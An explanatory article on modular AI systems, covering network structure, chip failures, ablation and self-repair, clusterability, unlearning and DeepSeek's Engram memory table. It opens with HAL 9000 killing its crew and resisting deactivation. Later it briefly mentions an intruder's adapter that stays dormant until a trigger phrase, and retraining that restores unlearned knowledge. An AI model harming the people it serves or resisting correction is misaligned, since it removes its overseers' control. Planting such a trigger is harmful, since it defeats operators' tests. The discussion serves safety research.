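# Modular AI systems whose parts can be removed or inspected

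## What it means to remove or inspect part of an AI system

A modular AI system consists of modules, which are parts with known boundaries that its operator can switch off, replace or examine one at a time. The operator is whoever runs the system and has the authority to change it. Engineers want modularity for ordinary reasons, such as easier repairs. Safety researchers would also like operators to be able to remove the part responsible for something dangerous a model has learned and keep the rest.

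The best-known depiction of such a machine is the fictional computer HAL 9000 in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL runs a spacecraft, kills most of its crew and locks the astronaut Dave Bowman outside. Bowman forces his way back in and goes to the "Logic Memory Centre", where each turn of a key releases a part of the computer's core, according to The Independent's *Story of the Scene*. As he removes the modules one by one, HAL's abilities fade, and it reverts to material from its earliest days and finally sings "Daisy Bell". In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he developed alongside the film, Bowman leaves the automatic functions running.

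In the scene, each board is assumed to hold an ability, so removing the board removes that ability and little else. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a safety guide that uses HAL as a worked example, still scores its "correctability" at zero. HAL is a black box to the crew and very hard to deactivate, and the astronauts have only a rudimentary knowledge of how it works. Removable boards are of limited use to people who don't know what is on them. With a real system, the first difficulty is finding anything that corresponds to the boards.

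### What a network consists of

A neural network is a very large calculation made of simple steps. For example, a unit that receives the numbers 3 and 4 might multiply them by 2 and −1 and add the results, giving 2×3 + (−1)×4 = 2. It usually then applies another simple rule before passing the result on. The multipliers, here 2 and −1, are called weights or parameters. They stay the same between requests and determine what the network does. The numbers that flow through the network, here 3, 4 and the result, are called activations, and the network computes them again for each input.

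Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block, which processes each position separately. Researchers think the MLP blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge. These blocks also contain most of the model's weights. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to running large models, gives the dimensions of Llama 3-70B, which has 70 billion weights. The model has 80 layers that pass 8,192 numbers per token from one to the next, and each MLP block widens these to 28,672. Each block has three weight matrices of 8,192 by 28,672, or about 705 million weights in total, so the 80 blocks contain about 56 billion weights, four fifths of the model.

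The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, divides the process into three steps. In the forward pass the network makes a prediction. The backward pass then works out the gradient, which tells how much the error L would change if each weight w moved slightly. Finally an update moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the update is

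w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. Nothing in this rule tells the network where to put a skill. Each example can nudge weights anywhere in the model, and a programmer who looks for the place where French went will find no record of it.

Some parts do have a boundary that somebody chose. An adapter is a small set of weights that engineers add to a finished model and train while the original weights stay fixed. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million entries. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together have about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Removing BA restores the original model exactly. An adapter is probably the closest thing in everyday use to one of HAL's boards, though removing it can't take away anything the model learned before the adapter was added.

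Mixture-of-experts models have another chosen boundary. They replace the single MLP block in most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

### Where the parts sit, and what happens when one goes missing

A model is stored as a set of files on disk, usually in several copies. To run the model, software loads the weights into the fast memory attached to the AI chips, although some designs keep large tables of learned content in the server's ordinary memory. One chip rarely has enough memory for all the weights. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3-70B takes up 140 gigabytes, while the Google chip in the example from *How To Scale Your Model* holds 16 gigabytes. The model would fill 8.75 of these chips, but in practice it needs 16 because the chips come in fixed arrangements.

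*LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers have two main ways to divide the model among the 16 chips. Tensor parallelism cuts every layer into slices, so each chip would hold a sixteenth of every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of whole layers, in this case five. Neither method sorts the weights by subject.

For example, a single sum inside one layer might use the weights 2, 1, −3 and 1, with the first two on chip A and the last two on chip B. If the activations are 1, 2, 1 and 1, chip A computes 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, chip B computes −3×1 + 1×1 = −2, and the total is 2. If chip B is removed, chip A normally waits for a number that never comes, and the service stops. If the software carried on regardless, the sum would be 4, and every later layer would work from the wrong value. Answers about French verbs and about chemistry would both suffer, because both depend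 on the same sum.

Real services mostly stop when a chip fails. According to Cao and colleagues, if any one chip fails, the whole copy of the model it belongs to stops working. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports that many systems running mixture-of-experts models then shut down and restart the entire job. In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured one such restart after the loss of a single chip, and the service was down for 348 seconds. Their repair method cut this to two pauses of 11 and 8 seconds.

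In the meantime, users face delays and lose unfinished work. Cao and colleagues simulated a failure in one of four copies of Llama 3-70B. The average wait for the first token of an answer rose from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds across the whole group, although only 2.7% of the requests in that period had been running on the failed copy. The other requests queued behind traffic redirected from that copy. The delays disappeared once the failed copy had reloaded its weights. The model lost no learned information because the files on disk remained intact.

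Mixture-of-experts models come nearer to the film, because a chip may hold whole experts and the router can skip the missing ones. Researchers disagree about whether it should. Sun and colleagues rule it out because, without the lost experts, later requests "are no longer executing the intended model". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, a recovery system built at Huawei, accept the loss as one option if it is small enough. To find out how small, they blocked the router in DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion weights, from choosing a given fraction of the experts.

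Removing every 32nd expert, as the failure of one chip in 32 would do, lowered the average score on ten tests from 0.683 to 0.679. Removing every second expert lowered it to 0.631. Scores on school-level arithmetic problems fell more than most, from 0.641 to 0.523, but no skill disappeared entirely.

The results were different when Li and colleagues deliberately chose which experts to block. For each test, they counted which experts the model used most and blocked the most-used half. The arithmetic score fell to 0.111, and the score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 0.845 to 0.584, so experts do differ in what they contribute. But the team reran only the test for which they had chosen the experts, so the result doesn't show whether arithmetic can be removed while everything else stays, which is what an operator would want to know.

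### Four things an operator can do

People speak loosely of "switching off" part of a model, and the phrase covers several operations with different effects.

The crudest form of removal is stopping the whole system. The operator ends the processes or cuts the power, with a software command or hardware stop controls, and doesn't need to understand the model's internals. This also stops everything useful the system does, and anyone with the files can start it again.

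Ablation switches off or deletes one part of a system while the rest keeps running, usually by setting the part's weights or output to zero. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers removed pieces of a brain to find out what they did. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) applied the method to artificial networks for the same purpose. Blocking experts in DeepSeek V3 was also an ablation. If a model fails at arithmetic after losing a part, that part may have contained the arithmetic, or it may only have passed along something the arithmetic needed. An operator can quickly undo a zeroed output, but removing a part permanently means erasing it from every copy on disk, including copies that other people hold.

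Replacement puts a different part, such as a retrained adapter, in the old one's place. Installing a new chip loaded with the same weights replaces the hardware but not the model, which behaves as before. New weights have to work with the rest of the network. Software can easily check that a new block accepts and returns 8,192 numbers. Checking that those numbers will have the same meaning in the rest of the network as the old block's did is much harder and requires testing.

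Reading part of a model does not change it. The operator copies weights or records activations during a run, and the model gives the same answer it would have given otherwise. These records can be large. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores some of its attention results for every earlier token. For Llama 3-70B, these take about 160 kilobytes per token even in a compact format, or 5.3 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Working out what the numbers represent is harder than collecting them, and is a research field of its own. Activations also partly encode users' text, so reading them may harm users.

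### Two senses of integrity

All of these operations except reading change what runs, so they may leave the system unsound. Soundness in this sense is called integrity, a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Integrity (glossary)* (2025), from the systems engineering handbook SEBoK, defines it both as the state of being whole and undivided and as the degree to which a system prevents unauthorised access or modification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines the two meanings in its entry *system integrity*, which requires that a system perform its intended function unimpaired and be free from unauthorised manipulation, whether intentional or accidental.

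For an AI system, integrity means that the whole system works as it did when its operator tested it, and that only people with authority have changed it. Either condition can fail alone. An authorised engineer who ablates a block and ruins the model's arithmetic has broken only the first. An intruder who adds an adapter that does nothing until a certain phrase appears has broken the second, even if every test score stays the same. A model running without one thirty-second of its experts is a less clear case. It scores almost the same, but it is not quite the system the operator tested, unless the operator also tested it without those experts.

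The two failures also call for different remedies. Repeating the tests can reveal damage, but it is a poor way to detect a careful intruder. A better protection against an intruder is to treat the weights as data and check their integrity. Under one definition that NIST records, data have integrity when they are changed only in a specified and authorised manner. An operator can check a weight file in this sense without knowing what any of the weights do.

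### Where to draw a boundary

Memory limits determine where a model is split across chips, so those splits are a poor guide to which parts can be separated. Two older ideas, neither of them about neural networks, are better guides.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior, so the details of what happens inside them hardly matter to it.

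Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at an even temperature. Simon represents this with a table of numbers, where r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. When the cubicles of each room are listed together, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. One thermometer per room is then enough for most purposes, and someone inspecting a complicated machine would hope for a similar simplification.

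Simon also argued that such systems are common because complex things that arise step by step tend to have stable parts inside them. In his example, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few minutes' work at each interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

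Simon's argument does not show that a trained network must have such parts too, because gradient training repeatedly adjusts a complete network and never needs a partly built one to stay stable. Simon pointed out that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that complex systems without this structure might be largely beyond our understanding. A later commentary, *Simon on complexity* (2013), finds his account significantly incomplete even for societies, because he never took up the theory of complex adaptive systems. Near-decomposability is best measured in each network rather than assumed, by checking how much the rest changes when one part does.

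Ten years after Simon, the software engineer David Parnas asked how programmers should divide up a program before writing it. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small program that lists all rotations of every line in a text ("the cat sat", "cat sat the", "sat the cat") in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each step (reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing them), and all the modules work directly on the same stored tables. In the other design, each module handles one decision that might later change. For example, one module handles how the lines are stored, and the others can access the lines only through a few fixed commands.

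If the programmers decide to store the text differently, they have to alter every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the other modules, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. This need not prevent an operator from looking inside. Parnas added that if basic modules never rely on the more elaborate ones built on top of them, one can remove the upper levels and still have a usable program. If the basic modules do rely on the others, portions of the program become much harder to remove.

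By this standard a transformer's layers make poor modules. Parnas advised against dividing a program into processing steps, which is what layers are, and every layer works directly on the numbers that earlier layers produced. He also observed that his two designs might be identical as running code, because they differed in the versions people use to change and understand the program. An ordinary trained network has only the running version. For it to have modules in Parnas's sense, somebody has to impose them before or during training, or find them afterwards and show that they meet his standard.

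Even if the parts of a system were better separated, someone would still have to decide who may alter or read them. Any access that lets an operator do so also creates a risk that a mistake can damage the whole system, or that an unauthorized person can change it or copy its contents. Removing that access protects the system in the form that was tested, but makes it harder for the operator to correct problems the tests missed.

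## Why ordinary trained networks do not come apart cleanly

An operator with full access to a model's weights still has to find a part that does only one thing. Ordinary training does not favor such parts, because a network that keeps French and chemistry in separate weights scores no better than one that mixes them if both make the same predictions.

*Seeing is Believing* (2023), a paper about training networks to be more modular, conjectures that ordinary training lacks an incentive for neurons that work together to connect mainly with one another. Swapping two neurons (the individual units of a layer), along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, its error, or the most popular penalties that engineers add during training. A neuron therefore has no meaningful neighbours. Brains lack this symmetry, which might explain why they are so much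 more modular.

### Shared neurons and scattered functions

Mixing can also let a network represent more features than it has neurons, which *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary et al., 2025) calls superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

For example, two neurons can represent three features. Suppose feature A sets the neurons to (1, 0), feature B sets them to (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). Plotted on a graph, these are three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. When B is present, the check for B gives 1 and the checks for A and C both give −0.5. Ignoring negative results then leaves only B.

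An operator cannot remove B alone by switching off either neuron. Switching off the second neuron leaves A intact, but B and C both become (−0.5, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both. Switching off the first neuron destroys A and weakens B and C from 1 to 0.75.

Conversely, one function is usually spread over many weights. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how networks learn. Training has to add new behaviour on some inputs while preserving old behaviour on others, so the total change in the weights superimposes many memories.

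### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

The obvious way to find out what the parts of a system do is to remove them one by one and see what fails. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. They used an exact simulation of the chip, based on wiring that the Visual6502 group had worked out from microscope images. They removed its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

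Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Because some of these transistors were needed for only one game, someone could wrongly conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". A transistor helps carry out some simple function, such as adding two binary digits, and isn't specific to any game. It might matter only to *Donkey Kong* because that game needs a certain operation while starting up and the other two don't. The finding is unlikely to hold for a fourth game. Removing the transistor to disable *Donkey Kong* would also disable an unknown number of other programs. The 1,565 "harmless" transistors may not be harmless either, since the only test was whether three games would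 start.

The result is awkward because this chip does have modules. Its designers gave it registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder for instructions, but removing single transistors revealed none of them. Jonas and Kording thought the experiment would have been more informative if the processor could have repeated a single operation. They also accepted that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they wouldn't call that understanding.

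Watching the transistors was no more reliable than removing them. Some switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Jonas and Kording show five examples, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar problem in language models. They looked for circuits, sets of parts that together cause a behaviour, for six tasks in five models. They first built circuits from MLP blocks and attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention part. For most tasks these circuits were consistent, and removing them substantially hurt performance. But removing another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent, and an operator would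 need a part that is both.

### Self-repair

When an operator ablates one part of a language model, later layers often make up for some of the loss, which also complicates removal. Researchers call this self-repair.

Measuring it requires a little more detail about how a transformer reaches an answer. Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total. At the end, the model converts this total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The amount that a part adds directly to the correct token's score is its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. The difference is the repair:

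self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Suppose the same model has a second head with a direct effect of 0.3, and no other component compensates for its loss. Removing it lowers the score by 0.3. An operator who ranked heads by how much ablating them lowers the score would put the second head above the first, although the first contributes more to the intact model.

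McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the first systematic measurements of this repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They used a model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. To ablate a layer's attention output, they replaced it with the output from a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

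An earlier explanation for this self-repair was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the sole cause, because their model repaired itself despite being trained without dropout. One of their guesses at the real cause was that training itself occasionally breaks a part, which would favour networks that still work when a part fails.

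Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads from several families of models as they processed ordinary text. Self-repair still occurred, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score even rose after a removal.

Perhaps 30% of the repair was a side effect of rescaling. Before it computes the scores, a transformer divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's score was 10, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and the rescaling multiplies everything by 1.02, the change in the score is

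(1.02 − 1) × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31

More than a third of the head's effect is hidden, even though no other part has changed its output at all.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single clear explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In their view, the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part were already opposing it in the intact model. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights as the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

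Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers turned it down in steps and measured how much other neurons contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution E followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the signal for the opposite answer replaces it. "Own" is what the neuron contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is a fixed number for each neuron. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the neuron contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a substitute that switched on when needed. One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal.

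Of the 81 neurons and similar units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative slope counterweights. They chose candidates linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. They also found the pattern in seven of ten attention heads on a different task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, but two tasks are little evidence for a general law.

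*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) supports part of this account. In one experiment, the researchers removed ten retrieval heads, one after another, from Pythia-410M, a small research model. Other heads had been lowering the scores of copied tokens, but this suppression weakened with the removals and had almost disappeared by the tenth. Meanwhile, the response from backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connection between the removed heads and the backups did not produce the same response, so the explanation is probably more complicated than some heads simply offsetting others.

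The practical danger is that the first few removals seem to do little damage. Once there is no suppression left to release, its release can no longer offset the damage from further removals, and tests on single parts give little warning of this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much such tests miss in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Earlier work had identified eight of them as backups for three main heads. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the figure to 94%.

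Testing parts in combination therefore helps if the operator knows which combinations to try. Trying them all soon becomes impractical, because a model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

### Measuring how separate the parts are

A network's weights are closely analogous to Simon's table of heat flows between cubicles, because they show how strongly each neuron in one layer is linked to each neuron in the next. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats neurons as points and weights as links, and uses an algorithm to sort the neurons into four clusters. It then calculates the n-cut, which adds up the share of each cluster's link strength that leads outside that cluster. A low n-cut means the clusters are nearly separate.

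*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) studied small image classifiers after pruning, which deletes weak connections. The trained networks often had a lower n-cut, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups, than all 320 versions of the same network with the weights randomly shuffled. Even so, they were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The paper therefore distinguishes absolute clusterability from relative clusterability, which is the comparison with shuffled networks. Relative clusterability may offer a clue to how training works, but an operator who wants to cut a network apart needs absolute clusterability.

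Golechha and colleagues use a simpler measure. If W_ij is the weight between neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next, clusterability is

C = (sum of W_ij² over pairs in the same cluster) ÷ (sum of W_ij² over all pairs)

Suppose each layer has two neurons, one in each cluster. The two weights inside the clusters are each 3, and the two weights between them are each 1. Then C = (9 + 9) ÷ (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. If all four weights were equal, C would be 0.5, which is also the average for two random clusters of equal size. When the researchers divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, C was about 0.6, so about 40% of the squared weight was between the clusters.

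The formula is smooth, so training can increase C directly. Golechha and colleagues subtracted a multiple of C from the usual error, so that training favoured strong links inside clusters and weak links between them. The separation worked well in small cases. A one-layer transformer that does clock-style arithmetic became completely clusterable and still solved its task perfectly. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the circuits for particular behaviours became smaller, which makes the network easier to inspect because each behaviour involves fewer parts.

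But the clusters did not specialise any more than before. The researchers tested this by running one cluster on its own and by switching off only one cluster. In the modular image classifier, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary classifier also specialised in certain classes. A Gemma model trained on chemistry questions showed hardly any specialisation in either version, and the ordinary version performed better. In GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster usually couldn't handle an example on its own.

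The formula for C does not account for subject matter, so a network could score a perfect 1 with its knowledge of chemistry split evenly across four clusters. Ordinary mixtures of experts have a similar weakness, because their experts have clear boundaries but no assigned subjects. Putting a chosen skill into chosen weights requires an additional signal, such as labels on the training data.

### Training knowledge out again

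An operator who can't find the right part to delete can try to train the knowledge away, which researchers call unlearning. It uses two sets of examples. The forget data cover what the model should no longer handle well, and the retain data cover what it should still do. In one simple version, training continues with the aim of making this quantity as small as possible:

L_retain − β · L_forget

L_retain and L_forget are the model's errors on the retain data and the forget data, and β sets how much weight forgetting gets. Training raises the error on the forget data while keeping the error on the retain data low, and it doesn't require knowing where the model stored the knowledge.

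What unlearning removes often comes back. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that brief further training on a few examples can rapidly restore it. As a toy example, suppose a model's answer depends on g × s, where long training has set s to 5 and g = 1 lets it through. Unlearning can raise the error on the forget data just by moving g to 0, which leaves most of what the model learned in the weights. A few examples are then enough to push g back towards 1, which restores the answer because s is still 5.

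To test whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed, Roland and colleagues retrain each model on 512 passages from the forgotten subject, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and keep the version that does best. Even a model that had never seen the subject would learn something from these passages, so the fair baseline is such a model. If an unlearned model picks up the subject faster than the baseline, it still had some of the knowledge. Roland and colleagues found that modules built in during training came close to the baseline and that unlearning did substantially worse.

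How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run this attack, but someone who can only send the model questions can't.

### Evidence for separable parts

Some papers from 2026 nevertheless report that ordinary networks contain parts an operator could move or delete. The weakest evidence comes from transplants. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave two closely related models the same mathematics problems and looked for the weight matrices whose activations differed most in size. They copied those matrices from the better model into the worse one, with no further training. In the most striking case, one of Microsoft's small Phi models improved its score from 6% to 12%, above the 8% of the model that supplied the matrices.

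The test had only 50 questions, and the score rose from three right answers to six, while the donor got four. The researchers also tried five different numbers of matrices on these questions and reported the best result. In another case, they copied 64 matrices into Gemma-2-2B from the version of it trained to follow instructions. That is about a third of the model's 182 matrices of this kind, too many to count as a small local part. Right answers rose from three to seven, but the donor got fifteen. Yoon and colleagues report no tests on other subjects and no comparison with randomly chosen matrices, so the results don't establish that they moved a mathematics module. The results do suggest that some parts can be copied between models with a common origin without making the models fail.

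*AI Engram* makes a stronger case. Neuroscientists use the word "engram" for the physical trace of a memory. Kwon and colleagues calculate the share of each weight matrix W that belongs to a chosen concept:

W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ records which activation patterns the concept's examples produce and how strongly, Σ⁻ records the same for everything the model should keep, and † is the matrix version of division. Suppose the concept is "cat", and cat pictures produce a certain pattern with strength 9 while all other pictures produce it with strength 1. The formula then assigns 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, of the weights' response to that pattern to the cat engram. If both kinds of picture produce a pattern with strength 4, the formula assigns half, and subtracting the engram weakens the response for both cats and everything else.

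In an image classifier with ten classes, subtracting an engram removed one class and left the other nine largely intact. On a score combining how well a network forgot that class and kept the others, the edited network reached 0.984 after the researchers tuned the strength of the edit, compared with 0.999 for a network retrained without the class. The researchers also tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights that had learned facts about invented authors. A measure of how exactly the model could reproduce the text to be forgotten fell from 1 to 0.028, while the best competing method reached 0.095. The calculation took about two minutes, and methods that retrain the model took tens of minutes.

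The edit was less clean by other measures. General usefulness fell from 1 to 0.926, a larger loss than the best competing methods caused. On a privacy score, where a model that had never seen the facts gets 1, the edited model got 0.645 and the best competitor 0.955. The main experiments also don't include brief retraining on the deleted facts, a test that unlearning often fails. Kwon and colleagues present the method as a complement to slower unlearning, not a replacement for it.

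An engram of this kind also lacks the known boundary that a module has. It is a set of numbers as large as the matrices it comes from, and it changes if the operator chooses different examples of what to keep. Kwon and colleagues show that a memory can be subtracted fairly accurately, but the model doesn't store it in a separate place.

The best evidence for natural modules concerns much broader abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that removed the neurons needed for one task and then tested the model on others. Removing neurons for a language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models still reasoned well but made grammatical mistakes. Removing neurons for reasoning about physical objects led the models to wrong conclusions, though their sentences were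 still well formed. This separation was less sharp, with about four times as much damage inside the domain as outside it.

Language models do seem to separate into broad domains, like the rooms of Simon's building, between which heat moves slowly. But the domains are very large. One of them, formal reasoning, covers arithmetic, logic and code, and removing neurons for one of its tasks cut accuracy on the others by 32%. An operator who wants to remove only a model's ability to write malicious software, and keep the rest of its programming ability, needs to separate much narrower abilities than these.

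## Keeping a model's memory apart from its computation

Finding where a trained network keeps a fact is hard, so some engineers now add a separate store for facts before training starts. The backbone, a stack of attention and MLP layers, does the computing. The store can be a table of learned numbers inside the model or a collection of readable text outside it, and this choice largely determines what an operator can inspect and delete.

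The best-documented table is Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026. It is unrelated to *AI Engram*, the method for subtracting a memory from ordinary weights. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that transformers use several layers to work out what a familiar name refers to. It reproduces an earlier analysis of a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the activations in the first two layers represent a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth layer they represent a royal title, by the fifth the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and only in the sixth Diana herself. The phrase means much the same thing every time, so a table could supply much of this information in one step.

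### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram adds a lookup to a few layers of a transformer, the 2nd and 15th of 30 in the main research model. The lookup runs at every token and begins by normalising the text. Ordinary tokenisers often assign different numbers to "Apple" and "apple", or to the same word with and without a space in front. Engram merges these variants, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%, so "Princess of Wales" and "princess of wales" retrieve the same entries.

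Engram then takes the last two tokens and the last three. If each word is one token, the sequences at "Wales" are "of wales" and "princess of wales". "Diana" is too far back to be in either, but it is part of the lookup two tokens earlier, at "Princess", where the three-token sequence is "diana , princess".

There are far too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so a formula called a hash converts a sequence into a row number. As a simplified example, suppose "princess", "of" and "wales" have the numbers 12, 5 and 31, and the table has 101 rows. The hash multiplies the three numbers by 3, 7 and 11, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101:

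(3×12 + 7×5 + 11×31) mod 101 = 412 mod 101 = 8

"Princess of wales" always maps to row 8, but other phrases may map to it too. If "cup" is 20 and "tea" is 38, "cup of tea" gives 513, which also leaves a remainder of 8. Engram reduces such mix-ups by using eight different hashes for each sequence length, each with its own table. If a second hash has multipliers of 5, 2 and 3 and a table of 103 rows, "princess of wales" maps to row 60 and "cup of tea" to row 18, so the two phrases no longer retrieve the same combination of rows.

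Each row holds a short list of numbers learned in training, like the model's other weights. Engram uses two sequence lengths with eight hashes for each, which gives 16 lists, and joins them into one long list, e.

So far the surrounding text has played no part. The phrase retrieves the same e in an obituary of Diana and in a review of a pub called the Princess of Wales. A gate therefore controls how much of e reaches the backbone. Engram multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e. It compares the key with h, the backbone's activations at that position, which already contain information from earlier in the text:

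α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d )

RMSNorm rescales a list so its entries have a typical size of 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, d is the number of entries, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose d is 4 and both lists are (1, 1, 1, 1) after rescaling. The products add up to 4, dividing by √4 gives 2, and α = σ(2) = 0.88. If the key is (−1, −1, −1, −1) instead, α = σ(−2) = 0.12 and most of the retrieved content is lost.

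Finally, Engram blends αv with values from neighbouring positions and adds the result to the backbone's running total. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens widest at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales". However, the model computes eight gate values per token, and the researchers chose to show those that best matched recognisable phrases.

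DeepSeek presents Engram as a way to improve the performance of a model of a given size, not as a safety measure. To test it, the researchers reduced the number of routed experts in a 27-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model from 72 to 55 per layer and used the freed weights for a table with 5.7 billion weights. Both versions were the same size and used the same amount of computation per token. With Engram, the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 57.4 to 60.4. The score on a set of hard reasoning problems rose more, from 50.9 to 55.9, probably because the early layers no longer had to assemble familiar phrases. The fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the original.

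In smaller experiments, models did best when the table replaced 20–25% of the weights left unused on any given token, and did worse when it replaced most of them.

### Why the table can sit in ordinary memory

In a mixture of experts, the router chooses each token's experts based on the activations, so it can't choose them until the computation reaches that layer. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, which the system has before it computes anything. The server can therefore keep the table in its ordinary (host) memory and send the required rows to the AI chip while the chip is still working on earlier layers.

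Cheng and colleagues measured the slowdown from attaching a table of 100 billion weights, held entirely in host memory, to the second layer of two ordinary models. Throughput fell by 1.9% in a model with 4 billion weights, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and by 2.8% in one with 8 billion, from 6,316 to 6,140. A larger table need not be slower, because the amount of data moved depends on how many rows the model reads, not on how many the table contains.

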